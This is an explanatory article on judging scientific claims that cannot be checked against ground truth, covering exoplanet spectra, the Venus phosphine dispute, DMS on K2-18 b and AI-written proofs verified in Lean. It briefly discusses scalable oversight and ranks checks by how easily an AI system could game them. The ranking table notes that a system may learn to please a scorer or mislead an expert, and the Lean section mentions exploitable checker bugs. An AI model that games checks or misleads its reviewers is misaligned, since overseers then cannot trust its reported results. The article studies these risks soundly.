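# Overseeing AI-Generated Scientific Claims Where Ground Truth Cannot Be Checked

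## Claims that nobody can check against the truth

Scientists usually check a claim by comparing it with the thing it describes. A chemist who reports methane in a flask can give the flask to a colleague to test. But when an astronomer reports methane in the air of a planet around another star, a colleague can only reanalyze the same faint light or wait for more of it. Vetting a claim like that means judging how someone arrived at it. AI systems now propose scientific findings too, some through arguments that few people can follow, and the people who must accept or reject those findings are in much the same position as the astronomer's colleague.

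The colleague lacks *ground truth*, the actual state of affairs against which someone could mark a claim right or wrong. For a planet's air, the ground truth is whatever molecules are in it, whether or not anyone can reach them.

### From starlight to a named gas

Two teams working from the same James Webb Space Telescope observations reported methane and water in the air of TOI-270 d, a planet of 4.8 Earth masses that circles its star every 11.4 days. Neither team had a picture of the planet, so both relied on light from its star. When TOI-270 d passes in front of the star, it blocks some of the light, and the thin ring of air around the planet blocks a little more at the wavelengths its gases absorb. Measuring the light at each wavelength gives a *spectrum*, in which gases leave characteristic dips or peaks.

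*Prospects for Detecting Signs of Life on Exoplanets in the JWST Era* (Seager, Welbanks and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into four steps. The telescope records pixels, software turns the pixels into a spectrum, model-fitting estimates the amounts of gas from the spectrum, and people decide what sort of planet would have such an atmosphere.

The signal is tiny to begin with. Suppose the absorbing ring is three scale heights thick, where a scale height $H$ is the climb over which air thins by a factor of about 2.7. The ring's area is roughly $2\pi R_p \times 3H$ for a planet of radius $R_p$, and dividing by the star's disc, $\pi R_s^2$, gives the fraction of starlight at stake:

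$$\frac{6HR_p}{R_s^2}$$

For the Earth and the Sun, this signal is about one part per million. Seager and colleagues put Webb's noise floor at 30 parts per million, so the telescope could not detect the signal from a twin of the Earth orbiting a twin of the Sun. The temperate planets that Webb can study orbit M dwarfs, which are half to a tenth of the Sun's size, so the same planet's signal is 4 to 100 times larger.

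M dwarfs also have dark spots, which can make the chain of inference fail at this step. A spot changes how large the planet seems at different wavelengths, so a bare rock can appear to have an atmosphere. In observations of TRAPPIST-1, a much-studied M dwarf with several Earth-sized planets, contamination from the star dominates the signal.

Turning pixels into a spectrum always involves assumptions, for instance about how the detector behaves. Mistakes at this stage tend to produce *systematics*, errors from the instrument or the data processing that, unlike random noise, do not average out. Averaging a hundred transits cuts random noise tenfold but does not reduce an error that shifts every transit the same way.

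The next step, *retrieval*, fits model atmospheres to the spectrum to infer which gases are present and how much of each. The models often have many adjustable quantities and the spectra few data points, so quite different atmospheres can fit the same spectrum. Most retrievals also treat the errors in the data as independent, although astronomers know they are correlated. A retrieval can even attribute a real feature to the wrong gas. Astronomers using the Hubble telescope reported water vapour on the planet K2-18 b, but later Webb observations showed none, and the Webb team attributed the same feature to methane.

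The two teams studying TOI-270 d agree that the signal is robust and that methane and water cause it, but they disagree about what kind of planet it is. Their estimates of the amounts differ slightly, and from that difference one team inferred a water-rich planet with a hot ocean on its surface, while the other inferred a rocky body under a deep mixture of hydrogen, water and methane. Attributing the methane to life would also require evidence of carbon dioxide with little carbon monoxide, and noisy spectra can leave the amounts of such gases uncertain by a factor of ten to a hundred or more.

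### Sigma and the Bayes factor

Astronomers attach numbers to claims like these, and two of the numbers come up constantly.

*Sigma* measures how unlikely a signal this strong would be if only random noise were present. Suppose a feature is 60 parts per million deep and random noise typically shifts such a measurement by 20. The feature is then a 3-sigma signal, and noise alone would produce a deviation that large, up or down, about once in 370 tries. The calculation covers only random noise, so it does not mean that the planet has methane with a probability of 369 in 370. If a star spot accounts for 30 of the 60 parts per million, the remaining 30 amount to 1.5 sigma, which noise produces about once in seven or eight tries.

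The two teams had the same pixels, and therefore the same random noise, so the difference between the amounts of gas they inferred for TOI-270 d came from how they analyzed those pixels. The difference was only 1 to 2 sigma, which would normally count as agreement because random noise could explain it.

A *Bayes factor* is the probability of the data under one model divided by their probability under another. To test for a gas such as methane, astronomers often fit two model atmospheres that are identical except that only one includes the gas. If the data are three times as probable under the model with methane, the Bayes factor is 3. A reader who began with odds of 1 to 9 on methane (10%) should move to 3 to 9 (25%). Papers often convert the Bayes factor to a number of sigmas, which introduces other problems.

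Seager and colleagues warn that this procedure can compare two incorrect models. A third model, such as one with a spotted star and no methane, might predict the data thirty times better than either, but if nobody fits it, the analysis will still report only the Bayes factor of 3 between the first two.

### Why the truth is out of reach

Nobody can check the methane claim directly because the measurement that would settle it has not been made yet. Seager and colleagues expect astronomers to keep "parallel interpretations" of some planets, perhaps until the next generation of observatories. Waiting for the measurement is possible but slow.

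In other cases the measurement is possible today but would take too much money or computation. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys AI research systems, which are AI agents or teams of agents that carry out one or more stages of research and report results. Some of these systems predict how a clinical trial will turn out. Running the trial would settle whether the prediction is right, but the prediction is meant to inform a trial that nobody has yet paid for. Without the trial, a reviewer can only confirm that the evidence the system cites exists and that the inference from it is not obviously fallacious. The problem is milder in chemistry, where researchers use machine-learned models of the forces between atoms because calculating those forces from basic physics takes a lot of computation. They could check any single prediction against the full calculation,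 but if they checked every one, they would have no use for the model.

Sometimes a claim comes with everything needed to check it, but people cannot follow it. In October 2026 OpenAI released several hundred AI-written mathematics papers, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. The next day, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *Shtetl-Optimized* that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs so far. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, called the central construction "some alien craziness." Proofs written by people have caused the same difficulty. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow admits that he gave up on fully understanding several celebrated results and trusted the authors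 and other readers instead.

A missing telescope may eventually be built and a missing trial may be funded, but neither time nor money makes an argument easier to follow. That difficulty grows as AI systems become more capable than the people who check them. AI safety researchers use the term *scalable oversight* for methods by which people, or weaker AI systems, supervise an AI whose work they could not judge unaided. In one such method, debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge. A claim can also face several of these obstacles at once. If an AI system interprets a planet's spectrum in a way no astronomer can reconstruct, and no existing telescope can examine the planet more closely, reviewers have little basis for judging the interpretation.

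### A ranking of checks

When a claim can't be checked against the truth, some of the remaining checks are much better than others. Ding and colleagues rank them in eight tiers by two criteria. The first is soundness, which is whether passing the check entails that the claim is true. The second is resistance to gaming, which is whether the check prevents a system from passing without justifying the claim.

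| Tier | Check | Where researchers use it | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Formal proof checker | Theorem proving | Whether the formal statement matches the intended claim |
| II | Executable tests | Coding agents | Whether a right output came from a wrong mechanism |
| III | Physical measurement or simulator | Automated laboratories | Why the result occurred, and anything the instruments miss |
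| IV | Tracing claims to cited sources | Literature reviews | Whether the sources support the conclusion |
| V | Learned or proxy scores | Automated research loops | Whether the system has learned to please the scorer |
| VI | Human expert judgment | Human–AI collaboration | Whether the system has misled the expert |
| VII | Agreement among AI agents, logs | Multi-agent systems | Whether anything independent supports the agreement |
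| VIII | The model's own judgment | AI models as graders | Nearly everything |

The two ends of this ranking are hard to dispute, but the middle is less certain. Ding and colleagues place human experts below learned scoring models because experts are slow and open to influence, yet they also warn that a learned scorer is itself a model that other models can game. An expert, by contrast, can ask a question that nobody anticipated. The order of these two tiers matters for astronomy because so many of its disputes are left to experts to judge.

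The tiers grade checks, not systems, and this point is more useful than their exact order. Ding and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that runs a telescope. Follow-up observations confirm or refute its decision about where to point, which is a tier III check. Its account of what a spectrum means falls to tier VI or lower because nothing in the loop tests it. The parts of the methane claim also differ in how well they are checked. A physical instrument measured the light from TOI-270 d's star, but the hot ocean rests on judgment. Ding and colleagues find that people often let the best-checked part of a result lend credibility to the rest, and a phrase like "Webb detected" encourages this.

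### What a proof checker can settle

On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that two classes of computation, VP and VNP, differ, as Leslie Valiant had conjectured in 1979. The proofs concern two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows $a, b$ and $c, d$, the determinant is $ad - bc$ and the permanent is $ad + bc$. In larger tables, each quantity combines one product for every way of choosing a single entry from each row and column, and a 20-by-20 table has about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ such products. The determinant can be calculated without writing them all out, but the permanent has no comparable shortcut. As Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Anthropic's proof establishes that any scheme of additions and multiplications for the permanent of an $n$-by-$n$ table needs at least $2^{\Omega((\log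 n)^{4/3})}$ operations (the Ω omits a constant), which eventually outgrows every fixed power of $n$. OpenAI's bound is slightly weaker, with 5/4 in place of 4/3.

Both proofs came with versions in Lean, a language for writing mathematics in such detail that a program can check each step. Breitner (2026), one of Lean's developers, explains in *Riemann con leche* that every proof has to pass a small trusted component, the kernel. The developers also recommend running each proof through several separately written checkers, in the hope that the checkers do not share a bug. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, judged that Lean certifies the two proofs considerably beyond what a journal would normally demand.

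Lean thus makes it possible to verify a proof that no one understands. The AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also from November 2026, runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean code, according to *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026). No one could read that much, but people can still know that the theorem is true.

People still have to do some checking. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, notes that Lean might verify a different theorem from the one intended. The kernel cannot detect this, so for VP ≠ VNP a person must read the formal definitions of the permanent and of a computation's size and confirm that they mean what mathematicians mean by them, which is far less work than following the proof. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, sets out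 tests for readers to apply to AI-generated Lean code before relying on it, and notes that nobody had yet applied them systematically to OpenAI's October papers. About 45% of those papers came with Lean code. A sign error has since invalidated three of the papers without it. Breitner recounts a short spike in bugs found in the checkers themselves in 2026, when AI models became good at finding them, but had seen no AI agent try to exploit one unless someone had asked it to.

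Lean could not verify in the same way that TOI-270 d has methane. It could check a proof that, given a particular model atmosphere and description of the noise, the data favour methane by a factor of 3. But the proof would take its premises about the star, the detector and the planet as given, and those could be wrong. For example, the star might have spots that the premises don't account for.

The most reliable check in the ranking therefore covers only claims whose truth depends on definitions and logic, and most of what scientists want to know depends on more than that. The judge, the person or weaker model that must decide whether an AI's claim is right, will often have some data, a chain of reasoning and other people's opinions. Can the judge use these to vet a claim when no one can check the answer?

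## Phosphine on Venus, 2020 to 2026

In September 2020 a team led by Jane Greaves of Cardiff University reported phosphine, a molecule of one phosphorus and three hydrogen atoms, in the atmosphere of Venus. On Earth the gas comes from microbes and human industry, and the reported detection made headlines as a possible sign of life. Within weeks other astronomers began reanalysing the team's data. Astronomers have since checked the claim in most of the ways possible without sampling the atmosphere, and they still disagree about whether the gas is there.

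### The 2020 report

*Phosphine Gas in the Cloud Decks of Venus* (Greaves, Richards and colleagues, 2020) describes a modest experiment meant to set an upper limit on the gas. The team had not expected to detect any. In June 2017 they observed Venus on five mornings with the James Clerk Maxwell Telescope (JCMT), a 15-metre radio dish in Hawaii. Phosphine absorbs radio waves at 266.94 GHz, a wavelength of about 1.1 millimetres. The deeper layers of Venus's atmosphere emit radio waves at that wavelength, so phosphine higher up should leave a narrow dip in the emission, called an absorption line.

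The JCMT spectrum had a dip at the wavelength where phosphine absorbs, between 3 and 7 times as large as the noise depending on how the team processed the data. In March 2019 the team looked again with ALMA, an array of radio dishes in Chile. The dip was 13 times the noise across the whole planet and nearly 15 times at middle latitudes, but they found no dip at the poles. From the JCMT dip, they estimated that phosphine made up about 20 parts per billion (ppb) of the atmosphere.

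Chemistry was the basis for calling this a possible *biosignature*, an observation that life could explain and that is hard to explain without it. Venus's air is oxidising, so any phosphorus in it should be bound to oxygen. The team considered about 75 reactions under thousands of combinations of conditions, and all of them fell short of the energy needed by 10 to 400 kilojoules per mole. Reactions driven by sunlight were too slow by a factor of ten thousand to a million. Lightning would produce at least ten million times too little of the gas, and volcanoes could supply enough only if Venus were more than 200 times as volcanically active as Earth.

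An argument by elimination depends on how complete its list of explanations is, and this one rested on little data. The only measurements of phosphorus in Venus's air came from the Soviet Vega probes, which could not identify the compounds it was in. In the companion chemistry paper, *Phosphine on Venus Cannot be Explained by Conventional Processes* (2020), the team therefore had to assume how much phosphorus vapour the clouds hold, and chose a generous figure that would make phosphine easier to produce. They could not make a similar assumption for reactions inside the cloud droplets, because almost nothing is known about them. The true explanation might also be an *unconceived alternative*, one that nobody has thought of yet. Greaves and colleagues accepted this, and wrote that even a confirmed detection would be "not robust evidence for life."

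The chemistry also bears on whether Venus has phosphine. If no known process can make the gas there, readers should start out doubting that it is present, and should ask for a more convincing spectral line than they would for a gas they expected.

### How subtracting a background can create a line

Venus is so bright at radio wavelengths that some of its radiation bounces around inside the telescope and reaches the detector late. The delayed waves add ripples to the spectrum, and these can be larger than the line astronomers are looking for. To find the line, they have to estimate the ripples and subtract them.

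Astronomers mark positions in such a spectrum by velocity, because a source moving towards or away from the Earth shifts its lines in frequency. Near 267 GHz, 1 km/s corresponds to 0.89 MHz. Greaves and colleagues took the part of the ALMA spectrum within 40 km/s of the expected line and fitted a 12th-order polynomial to it,

$$b(v) = a_0 + a_1v + a_2v^2 + \dots + a_{12}v^{12},$$

where $v$ is the velocity. They left out the middle, from −5 to +5 km/s, because a flexible curve fitted there would have removed any line along with the ripples. Then they let the curve run across the gap and subtracted it everywhere.

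With 13 adjustable coefficients, the curve can follow most of the wiggles outside the gap, so subtracting it leaves that part of the spectrum very flat. The curve is not fitted to the data inside the gap, so a wiggle there remains after the subtraction and stands out against the artificially flat background.

Snellen, Guzman-Ramirez and colleagues (2020), in *Re-analysis of the 267-GHz ALMA observations of Venus*, showed this with the team's own scripts. They reproduced the phosphine line at about 18 times the noise, then applied the same treatment to five other wiggles within 60 km/s of it. All five became lines more than 10 times the noise, three in absorption and two in emission, at frequencies that match no plausible molecule. When they used a third-order polynomial instead, the phosphine dip was only about twice the noise. It was roughly as deep as before, a little under one part in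 ten thousand of Venus's glow, but the scatter around it was three times as large.

Even a 2-sigma dip means little in data like these. A pure sine wave peaks at 1.4 times its own standard deviation, so ripples alone regularly produce dips of nearly 2 sigma. ALMA combines signals from pairs of dishes, and the result also depended on which pairs the team used. Greaves and colleagues had dropped pairs less than 33 metres apart, where the ripples were worst. Snellen and colleagues tried cut-offs of 20 and 50 metres, and no cut-off, and the dip did not rise above the noise in any of these cases.

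Greaves and colleagues had checked for this problem and reported that their fit did not create lines at arbitrary positions. The five false lines don't quite contradict that report, because Snellen and colleagues chose those wiggles by eye. Their result shows that the method can create a false line, but not how often it would do so at a frequency fixed in advance.

Thompson (2020), in *The statistical reliability of 267 GHz JCMT observations of Venus*, tested the team's procedure on the JCMT data by running it at about 4,500 positions in the spectrum, each time as if a line belonged there. A quarter of the runs produced a deeper dip than the phosphine one, and with a simpler low-order fit 65% did. These figures are rough because the positions overlap heavily and together cover only about 156 km/s, which has room for about sixteen positions that don't overlap. Still, the figures don't suggest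 that the phosphine dip is unusual.

The discoverers have not accepted this. One of them, Clements, estimates in *Venus Phosphine* (2024) that the chance of an artefact at exactly the right frequency is about 1%, and that the chance of one in both telescopes' data is far lower. Clements does not show the calculation, but it evidently counts only artefacts that closely match the line's frequency, whereas Thompson counted any dip within 5 km/s. Combining the two telescopes' chances also assumes that their errors are independent. The ripples probably are, since the instruments are so different. The choices about what to mask and which data to drop are less independent, because the same people made them for both telescopes, knowing where the line should be.

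### The calibration error

Much of the ripple in the ALMA data came from a calibration error, which the observatory corrected in late 2020. Snellen and colleagues saw no clear phosphine line in the corrected data, though they had not yet examined the data in detail. Greaves, Richards and colleagues (2020), in *Re-analysis of Phosphine in Venus' Clouds*, still found a line at about 5 sigma. Wright (2020), in *The Venus Phosphine Debate Continues*, reported their new estimate as 1 to 4 ppb averaged over the planet, with peaks of 5 to 10 ppb. Greaves defended the 5-sigma level as the standard that physicists had applied to the Higgs boson. But the team noted in its reanalysis that ripples remained in the corrected spectrum, and the sigma value does not account for them.

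The correction weakened the claim more than the drop from 15 sigma to 5 suggests. In September the team had given four reasons for trusting the line. The first was that two telescopes had detected it at comparable depth. The team had also stressed that the amount of phosphine need not have changed between 2017 and 2019. Once the ALMA figure fell to a few ppb, the two observations agreed only if the abundance had changed about tenfold, and the team now proposed that it had.

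Geronimo Villanueva of NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center and colleagues found no phosphine line in the ALMA data in *No evidence of phosphine in the atmosphere of Venus by independent analyses* (2020). Their upper limit was about 1 ppb, according to *Venus, Phosphine and the Possibility of Life* (2023), a review of the dispute. The discoverers replied that Villanueva's team had included the closely spaced dishes and the parts of the planet with the worst artefacts, which would hide a faint line. In a second reply, *Recovery of Spectra of Phosphine in Venus' Clouds* (2021), Greaves, Richards and colleagues recovered the line with three different calibration methods. That makes a remaining calibration fault less likely, but it doesn't settle which dishes to include. That disagreement has no obvious resolution, because it is good practice both to leave out bad data and to distrust a signal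 that appears only after data have been left out.

### Sulfur dioxide

Even a real line could have come from another gas. Sulfur dioxide, which is present on Venus, absorbs only 1.3 km/s away from phosphine, and the reported line was about 4 km/s wide. Villanueva and colleagues attributed the JCMT line to sulfur dioxide. In *Claimed detection of PH3 in the clouds of Venus* (2021), Lincowski and colleagues argued that sulfur dioxide in the mesosphere, the layer above the clouds, explained both the JCMT detection and the weak ALMA results.

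The discoverers had anticipated that sulfur dioxide might imitate phosphine. Sulfur dioxide has a second line at 267.54 GHz, which should have appeared in the ALMA data if there was enough of the gas to do this. They did not see it, and calculated that sulfur dioxide supplied less than 10% of the signal. That limit applies to March 2019, but the JCMT line dates from June 2017. They argued that the JCMT line was too wide for sulfur dioxide and would have required an extreme amount of it. *Phosphine in Venus' Clouds*, a later set of slides by Clements, Greaves and Tang, also cites a measurement of another sulfur dioxide line from about the same time as the JCMT observation.

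Clements adds that the centre of the line is about 3 sigma from where a sulfur dioxide line would be. The figures in the 2020 paper were less decisive. The main ALMA fit put the centre at 0.7 ± 0.3 km/s, almost exactly halfway between phosphine at 0 and sulfur dioxide at 1.3. A simpler fit gave 0.3 ± 0.3 km/s, which favours phosphine.

Two of the objections contradict each other. Thompson found no significant line from either gas in the JCMT data, while Lincowski and colleagues took the line to be real and explained it. Either objection, if correct, would defeat the claim, so the discoverers have to answer both.

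Lincowski and colleagues also suggested two ways to help decide between phosphine and sulfur dioxide. Astronomers could observe the 266.94 GHz line together with the stronger sulfur dioxide lines nearby, preferably with a single dish, and they could look for a second phosphine line at another frequency.

### What other instruments found

Several teams looked for phosphine at other wavelengths. Therese Encrenaz of the Paris Observatory and colleagues searched infrared spectra and set an upper limit of 5 ppb at the cloud tops. Three of the 2020 discoverers, including Greaves, co-authored that paper. *Life in the clouds of Venus* (Vidal and Bibas, 2026) cites a search of spectra from the Venus Express orbiter that also yielded only upper limits.

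The only measurement from inside the atmosphere dates from 1978, when a Pioneer Venus probe carried a mass spectrometer, which sorts molecules by weight, down through the clouds. In 2021 Mogul and colleagues reanalyzed its data and reported signs of phosphine at parts-per-million levels, at least a hundred times what the radio telescopes suggested for the air above. Clements treats this as independent support, and the ripples in the radio telescope data don't affect the spectrometer. But phosphine and hydrogen sulfide both weigh about 34 atomic mass units and differ by only 0.01. Kane, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *The Venus Benchmark*, a study of what a future probe could add, note that the old mass spectrometers had limited mass resolution and calibration problems.

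NASA used SOFIA, a telescope in a converted airliner, to look for phosphine on Venus during three flights in November 2021. The observations covered heights of 75 to 110 km in the planet's atmosphere, according to Science Focus' *Venus*. Cordiner and colleagues analysed the spectra and concluded that there was less than 0.8 ppb of phosphine. Greaves, Petkowski and colleagues (2023), in *Comment on “Phosphine in the Venusian Atmosphere”*, reprocessed the same spectra without some calibration signals that they blamed for artefacts, and found a candidate line at 5.7 sigma, corresponding to about 3 ppb.

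In the same comment, they suggested that sunlight might destroy phosphine, which could reconcile the high and low results. There should then be little phosphine where the observed air has just passed through daylight and more where it is coming out of the night. The results available by then seemed to follow this pattern. The hypothesis is reasonable, since other gases on Venus vary too, but the team formed it after seeing the results it explains.

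The hypothesis can only reconcile observations from different dates. Much of the dispute is between teams that get different answers from the same spectra, which no change on Venus can explain.

| Data | The discoverers' reading | Other readings |
|---|---|---|
| JCMT, June 2017 | About 20 ppb | Thompson: no significant line. Lincowski and colleagues: sulfur dioxide |
| ALMA, March 2019 | 1 to 4 ppb on average, after recalibration | Villanueva and colleagues: no line, with a limit of about 1 ppb |
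| SOFIA, November 2021 | About 3 ppb | Cordiner and colleagues: less than 0.8 ppb |

### The JCMT-Venus campaigns

A *reanalysis*, in which a second team processes the same data, can expose a mistake but cannot add new observations. Clements now leads JCMT-Venus, which has 200 hours of telescope time for its first three campaigns. It uses a new receiver that records phosphine, sulfur dioxide and a form of water at once. Lincowski and colleagues had recommended observing the two disputed gases, phosphine and sulfur dioxide, simultaneously. The first campaign alone produced 140 times as much information as the JCMT data behind the original claim.

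The best evidence from it so far concerns sulfur dioxide. *JCMT-Venus* (Tang, Clements and colleagues, 2026), a journal paper accepted that November, reports sulfur dioxide levels of 0 ± 2 ppb in February 2022, 23 ppb in July 2023 and 46 ppb in August and September 2023. Slides by Clements and colleagues show a phosphine line from a campaign in which sulfur dioxide was very weak, so if the line is real, sulfur dioxide did not cause it.

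Whether the phosphine signal is real depends on the ripples in the spectrum. Tang and colleagues found that these vary from scan to scan by amounts "large enough to mimic or destroy an absorption feature." A polynomial would need a very high order to follow them over the wider spectrum, so the team breaks the spectrum down into waves, identifies those that make up the ripples and subtracts them. This method still masks a gap about 2 km/s wide where the line should be, a weakness it shares with the polynomial fits. The team now tests for the resulting error by inserting artificial lines of known strength into each day's data, usually at 102 positions away from the real line, and running the whole procedure on each. The spread in the recovered amounts sets the error bars, which therefore include the effect of leftover ripples. This answers much of Thompson's objection, but the paper applies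 the test only to water and sulfur dioxide and gives no phosphine result.

The slides describe another approach that needs no fitted curve. The ripples come from the telescope and stay at roughly the same frequency, while a line from Venus drifts as the planet's speed relative to the Earth changes. Subtracting late scans from early ones should cancel the ripples and turn a real line into a dip next to a peak, separated by the change in speed. This method gives an analyst much less opportunity to create a false line. Clements and colleagues show phosphine results from it, including a preliminary difference between day and night, but give no statistical significance for them.

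Other preliminary results are harder to reconcile. Clements reports a broader phosphine line that implies about 0.3 parts per million at an altitude of 55 km, which is close to the Pioneer Venus figure but some 60 times the infrared limit for the cloud tops. The narrow line is also hard to explain, because the fitting removes the broad part of a line, which comes from the dense air near the clouds, and leaves a core that comes from thin air far above them. The discoverers' own models predict that phosphine above 80 km lasts less than 1,000 seconds (about 17 minutes), so something would have to replace it constantly, or the narrow line would have to come from lower down than expected. In their 2021 reply, Greaves and colleagues suggested how either might happen and said that both needed substantial further testing.

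In September 2026 the group was due to present a "re-detection" of phosphine at the Europlanet Science Congress in The Hague. The abstract, also titled *JCMT-Venus* (Tang, Clements and colleagues, 2026), lists the new detection and its robustness as topics for discussion but does not give the statistical significance or the phosphine abundance. A literature search in December 2026 found no published paper on phosphine from these campaigns and no confirmation by an outside group.

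The observations and receiver are new, but the original claim came from the same telescope, and three of the abstract's five authors signed the 2020 paper. When the group announced preliminary results in 2024, Chemistry World ran the headline *Controversial phosphine findings on Venus corroborated*. "Corroborated" is a strong word for a result that comes from the people who made the claim. The raw data are in a public archive, so another team could independently reanalyze the new line, as Snellen and Thompson did with the old one.

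### How astronomers and the public received the claim

Clements's account of the reception is partly a defence. Clements writes that the detection "has survived all challenges", but also that acceptance is far from universal. The second statement fits the published record better. Clements also recommends publishing the data, and both Snellen's team and Thompson thanked the discoverers for releasing the scripts that made their criticism possible. Clements warns that scepticism can block the observations that would resolve it, because the committees that assign telescope time are reluctant to use it on a result they doubt. The team had this problem at some telescopes, Clements reports, and he suggests approaching observatory directors, who can award time at their own discretion.

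A further lesson, that "some people will never be convinced", is less useful. It may be true, but it gives an outsider no way to tell a stubborn critic from a correct one. The critics in this case identified specific problems, and the calibration error shows that the original analysis had a serious one. Relations still stayed cordial, and Wright reports that Villanueva praised the team for holding back its first result until a second telescope had detected the line.

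Clements cites a combined readership of more than 15 billion for coverage of the phosphine claim, a figure that must count many people repeatedly. The team had agreed to present life as only one possible explanation, yet at least one journalist thought they were suggesting that penguins, whose droppings give off phosphine, came from Venus. Vidal and Bibas, who assess the episode's scientific, social and psychological impact separately, cite news stories that show how quickly the coverage reversed. CNN reported a gas "that signifies life" on September 14, 2020, and a Forbes headline of October 22 declared "Venus Is Dead!", though the evidence justified neither statement.

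### What would settle it

The most useful result from Earth would be a detection of phosphine at a second frequency, by a team with no stake in the first detection. Earth's atmosphere strongly absorbs many of the candidate frequencies, and Greaves and colleagues thought that observing them might require a large airborne or space telescope. SOFIA was such a telescope, and researchers disagreed about its data too.

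A probe can visit Venus, unlike a planet around another star. NASA selected the DAVINCI mission in 2021 and plans to launch it in the early 2030s. It will drop a sphere through the atmosphere for about an hour. Kane and colleagues describe a mass spectrometer on board that will measure trace gases at parts-per-billion sensitivity. They do not list phosphine among its targets, but an instrument that sensitive should be able to test the parts-per-million claims for the clouds, provided it can separate phosphine from hydrogen sulfide. The measurements begin at about 70 km, below the 80 to 110 km where the narrow radio line would arise. Finding no phosphine would therefore rule out large amounts in the clouds the probe fell through, and remove the most obvious source of the radio line, but it would not directly test the air where the line forms.

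Greaves leads a proposal for VERVE, a small spacecraft that would map phosphine and other hydrogen-bearing gases at Venus. The Royal Astronomical Society's *Life on Venus?* (2025) says the proposal is to the European Space Agency. VERVE would travel with another mission and separate on arrival. It would observe Venus from much closer than any radio telescope, but the team that made the phosphine claim would again be running the observations.

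Rocket Lab, a private launch company, has a probe that could arrive sooner, but in September 2026 it was still waiting for the company's new Neutron rocket, according to David (2026) in *Rocket issues delay 1st-ever private mission to Venus*. The probe's only instrument, which *The Venusian Chronicles* (2025) calls an autofluorescing nephelometer, shines light on cloud droplets to detect the glow that organic compounds give off. Phosphine is a gas and contains no carbon, so the instrument could pass through a cloud full of it without detecting any.

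## Dimethyl sulfide on the exoplanet K2-18 b

Since 2023, a team led by Nikku Madhusudhan of the University of Cambridge has reported signs of dimethyl sulfide (DMS) in the atmosphere of K2-18 b, a planet of 8.6 Earth masses that orbits a red dwarf star. The reports drew wide attention because on Earth this gas comes overwhelmingly from marine plankton and algae. No spacecraft can sample the planet's air to check them. Astronomers have had to consider hundreds of other gases that might explain the signal, whereas the debate over phosphine on Venus was mostly about ripples in the data and one alternative gas.

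### The transit and the claim

In April 2024 Webb recorded the star's mid-infrared light for nearly six hours, including the 2.7 hours that K2-18 b took to cross in front of it. Software sorted the light into 29 wavelength bands and fitted the dip in brightness in each one. The dip is slightly deeper in bands where the planet's atmosphere absorbs more light.

For K2-18 b, the average dip is about 2,820 parts per million. If the air is mostly hydrogen at about 280 K, its scale height is around 80 km, and the formula for the absorbing ring gives a signal of roughly 80 parts per million. Welbanks, Nixon and colleagues (2025), in *The Challenges of Detecting Gases in Exoplanet Atmospheres*, measured the average dip to within about 22 parts per million by combining all the bands, which implies an error of about 120 parts per million in a typical band. That error is larger than the signal, so no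 single band could reveal a gas, and any detection has to come from a pattern across many bands.

Madhusudhan's team found the first hint of DMS in two transits that they observed in 2023, in the near infrared, with two different instruments. They found methane at about 5 sigma, carbon dioxide at about 3 and DMS at up to 2.4. The DMS figure depended on how they combined the two spectra. Two instruments may not measure transit depth on exactly the same scale, so astronomers often let the fit shift one spectrum up or down by a constant, called an offset. With an offset, which the team preferred, the significance of DMS fell to about 1 sigma.

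DMS has several strong features in the mid infrared, and the 2024 observation needed no offset because one detector covers the whole range. The team began with a model containing 20 gases. Only dimethyl disulfide (DMDS), a related compound that living things also make, stood out, and when they removed it from the model, DMS stood out instead. They then reduced the model to methane and carbon dioxide, and compared it with versions that also included DMS, DMDS or both. The data were 17.5 to 68 times as probable with the sulfur gases as without them.

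The team's 2025 paper reported this as 3-sigma evidence for "DMS and/or DMDS". The university's press release said there was "a 0.3% probability that they occurred by chance", according to *Exoplaneteers Keep Overestimating Sigma Significances* (Kipping and Benneke, 2025).

### Three sigma, or twenty to one

Exoplanet papers usually give the natural logarithm of the Bayes factor, $\ln B$. A value of 3 means that $B = e^3 \approx 20$, or odds of 20 to 1 for someone who began with even odds. The model without the molecule then keeps a probability of

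$$\frac{1}{1+B} = \frac{1}{21} \approx 4.8\%.$$

Under the usual conversion, the same Bayes factor corresponds to about 3 sigma, or a p-value (the chance that noise alone would produce a signal at least this strong) of about 0.003. Treating that p-value as the probability that the sulfur gases are absent understates that probability by a factor of about 16.

The conversion comes from a formula that the statistician Thomas Sellke and colleagues published in 2001:

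$$B \le \frac{-1}{e\,p\ln p}.$$

The formula from Sellke's team gives the largest Bayes factor $B$ that could go with a given p-value $p$. They wanted to show how weak the evidence from ordinary p-values is. A p-value of 0.05, for example, corresponds to a Bayes factor of at most 2.5. Exoplanet researchers began using the formula in reverse, converting $B$ to $p$ and then to sigma, after Björn Benneke and Sara Seager suggested this in an influential 2013 paper as a guide for colleagues unfamiliar with Bayes factors.

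Benneke now rejects converting Bayes factors to sigma. Kipping and Benneke argue that because the formula contains an inequality, the sigma it gives is only an upper limit, and that the 2025 paper should have reported "less than 3-σ". They also show that the choice of conversion is arbitrary. The customary method converts a Bayes factor of 20 to 3 sigma, while the alternatives they list give values from about 1.7 to 2.4. They recommend reporting the odds without sigma.

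That recommendation is sound, but the argument about an upper limit seems to have the inequality backwards. Under the formula, a p-value of 0.01 allows a Bayes factor of at most 8, and a p-value of 0.001 allows one of up to 53. A Bayes factor of 20 therefore implies a p-value of 0.003 or less, which makes 3 sigma a lower limit. *Bayesian Model Comparison and Significance* (Thorngren, Sing and Mukherjee, October 2025) makes this correction and adds that the lower limit is worthless too. Sellke's formula applies to a test with one adjustable quantity and an existing p-value, but a retrieval has a dozen or more adjustable quantities and no p-value until someone chooses a test. In an artificial example where the usual method gave 4.4 sigma, two standard tests on the same data gave p-values of 0.02 and 0.03, or little more than 2 sigma.

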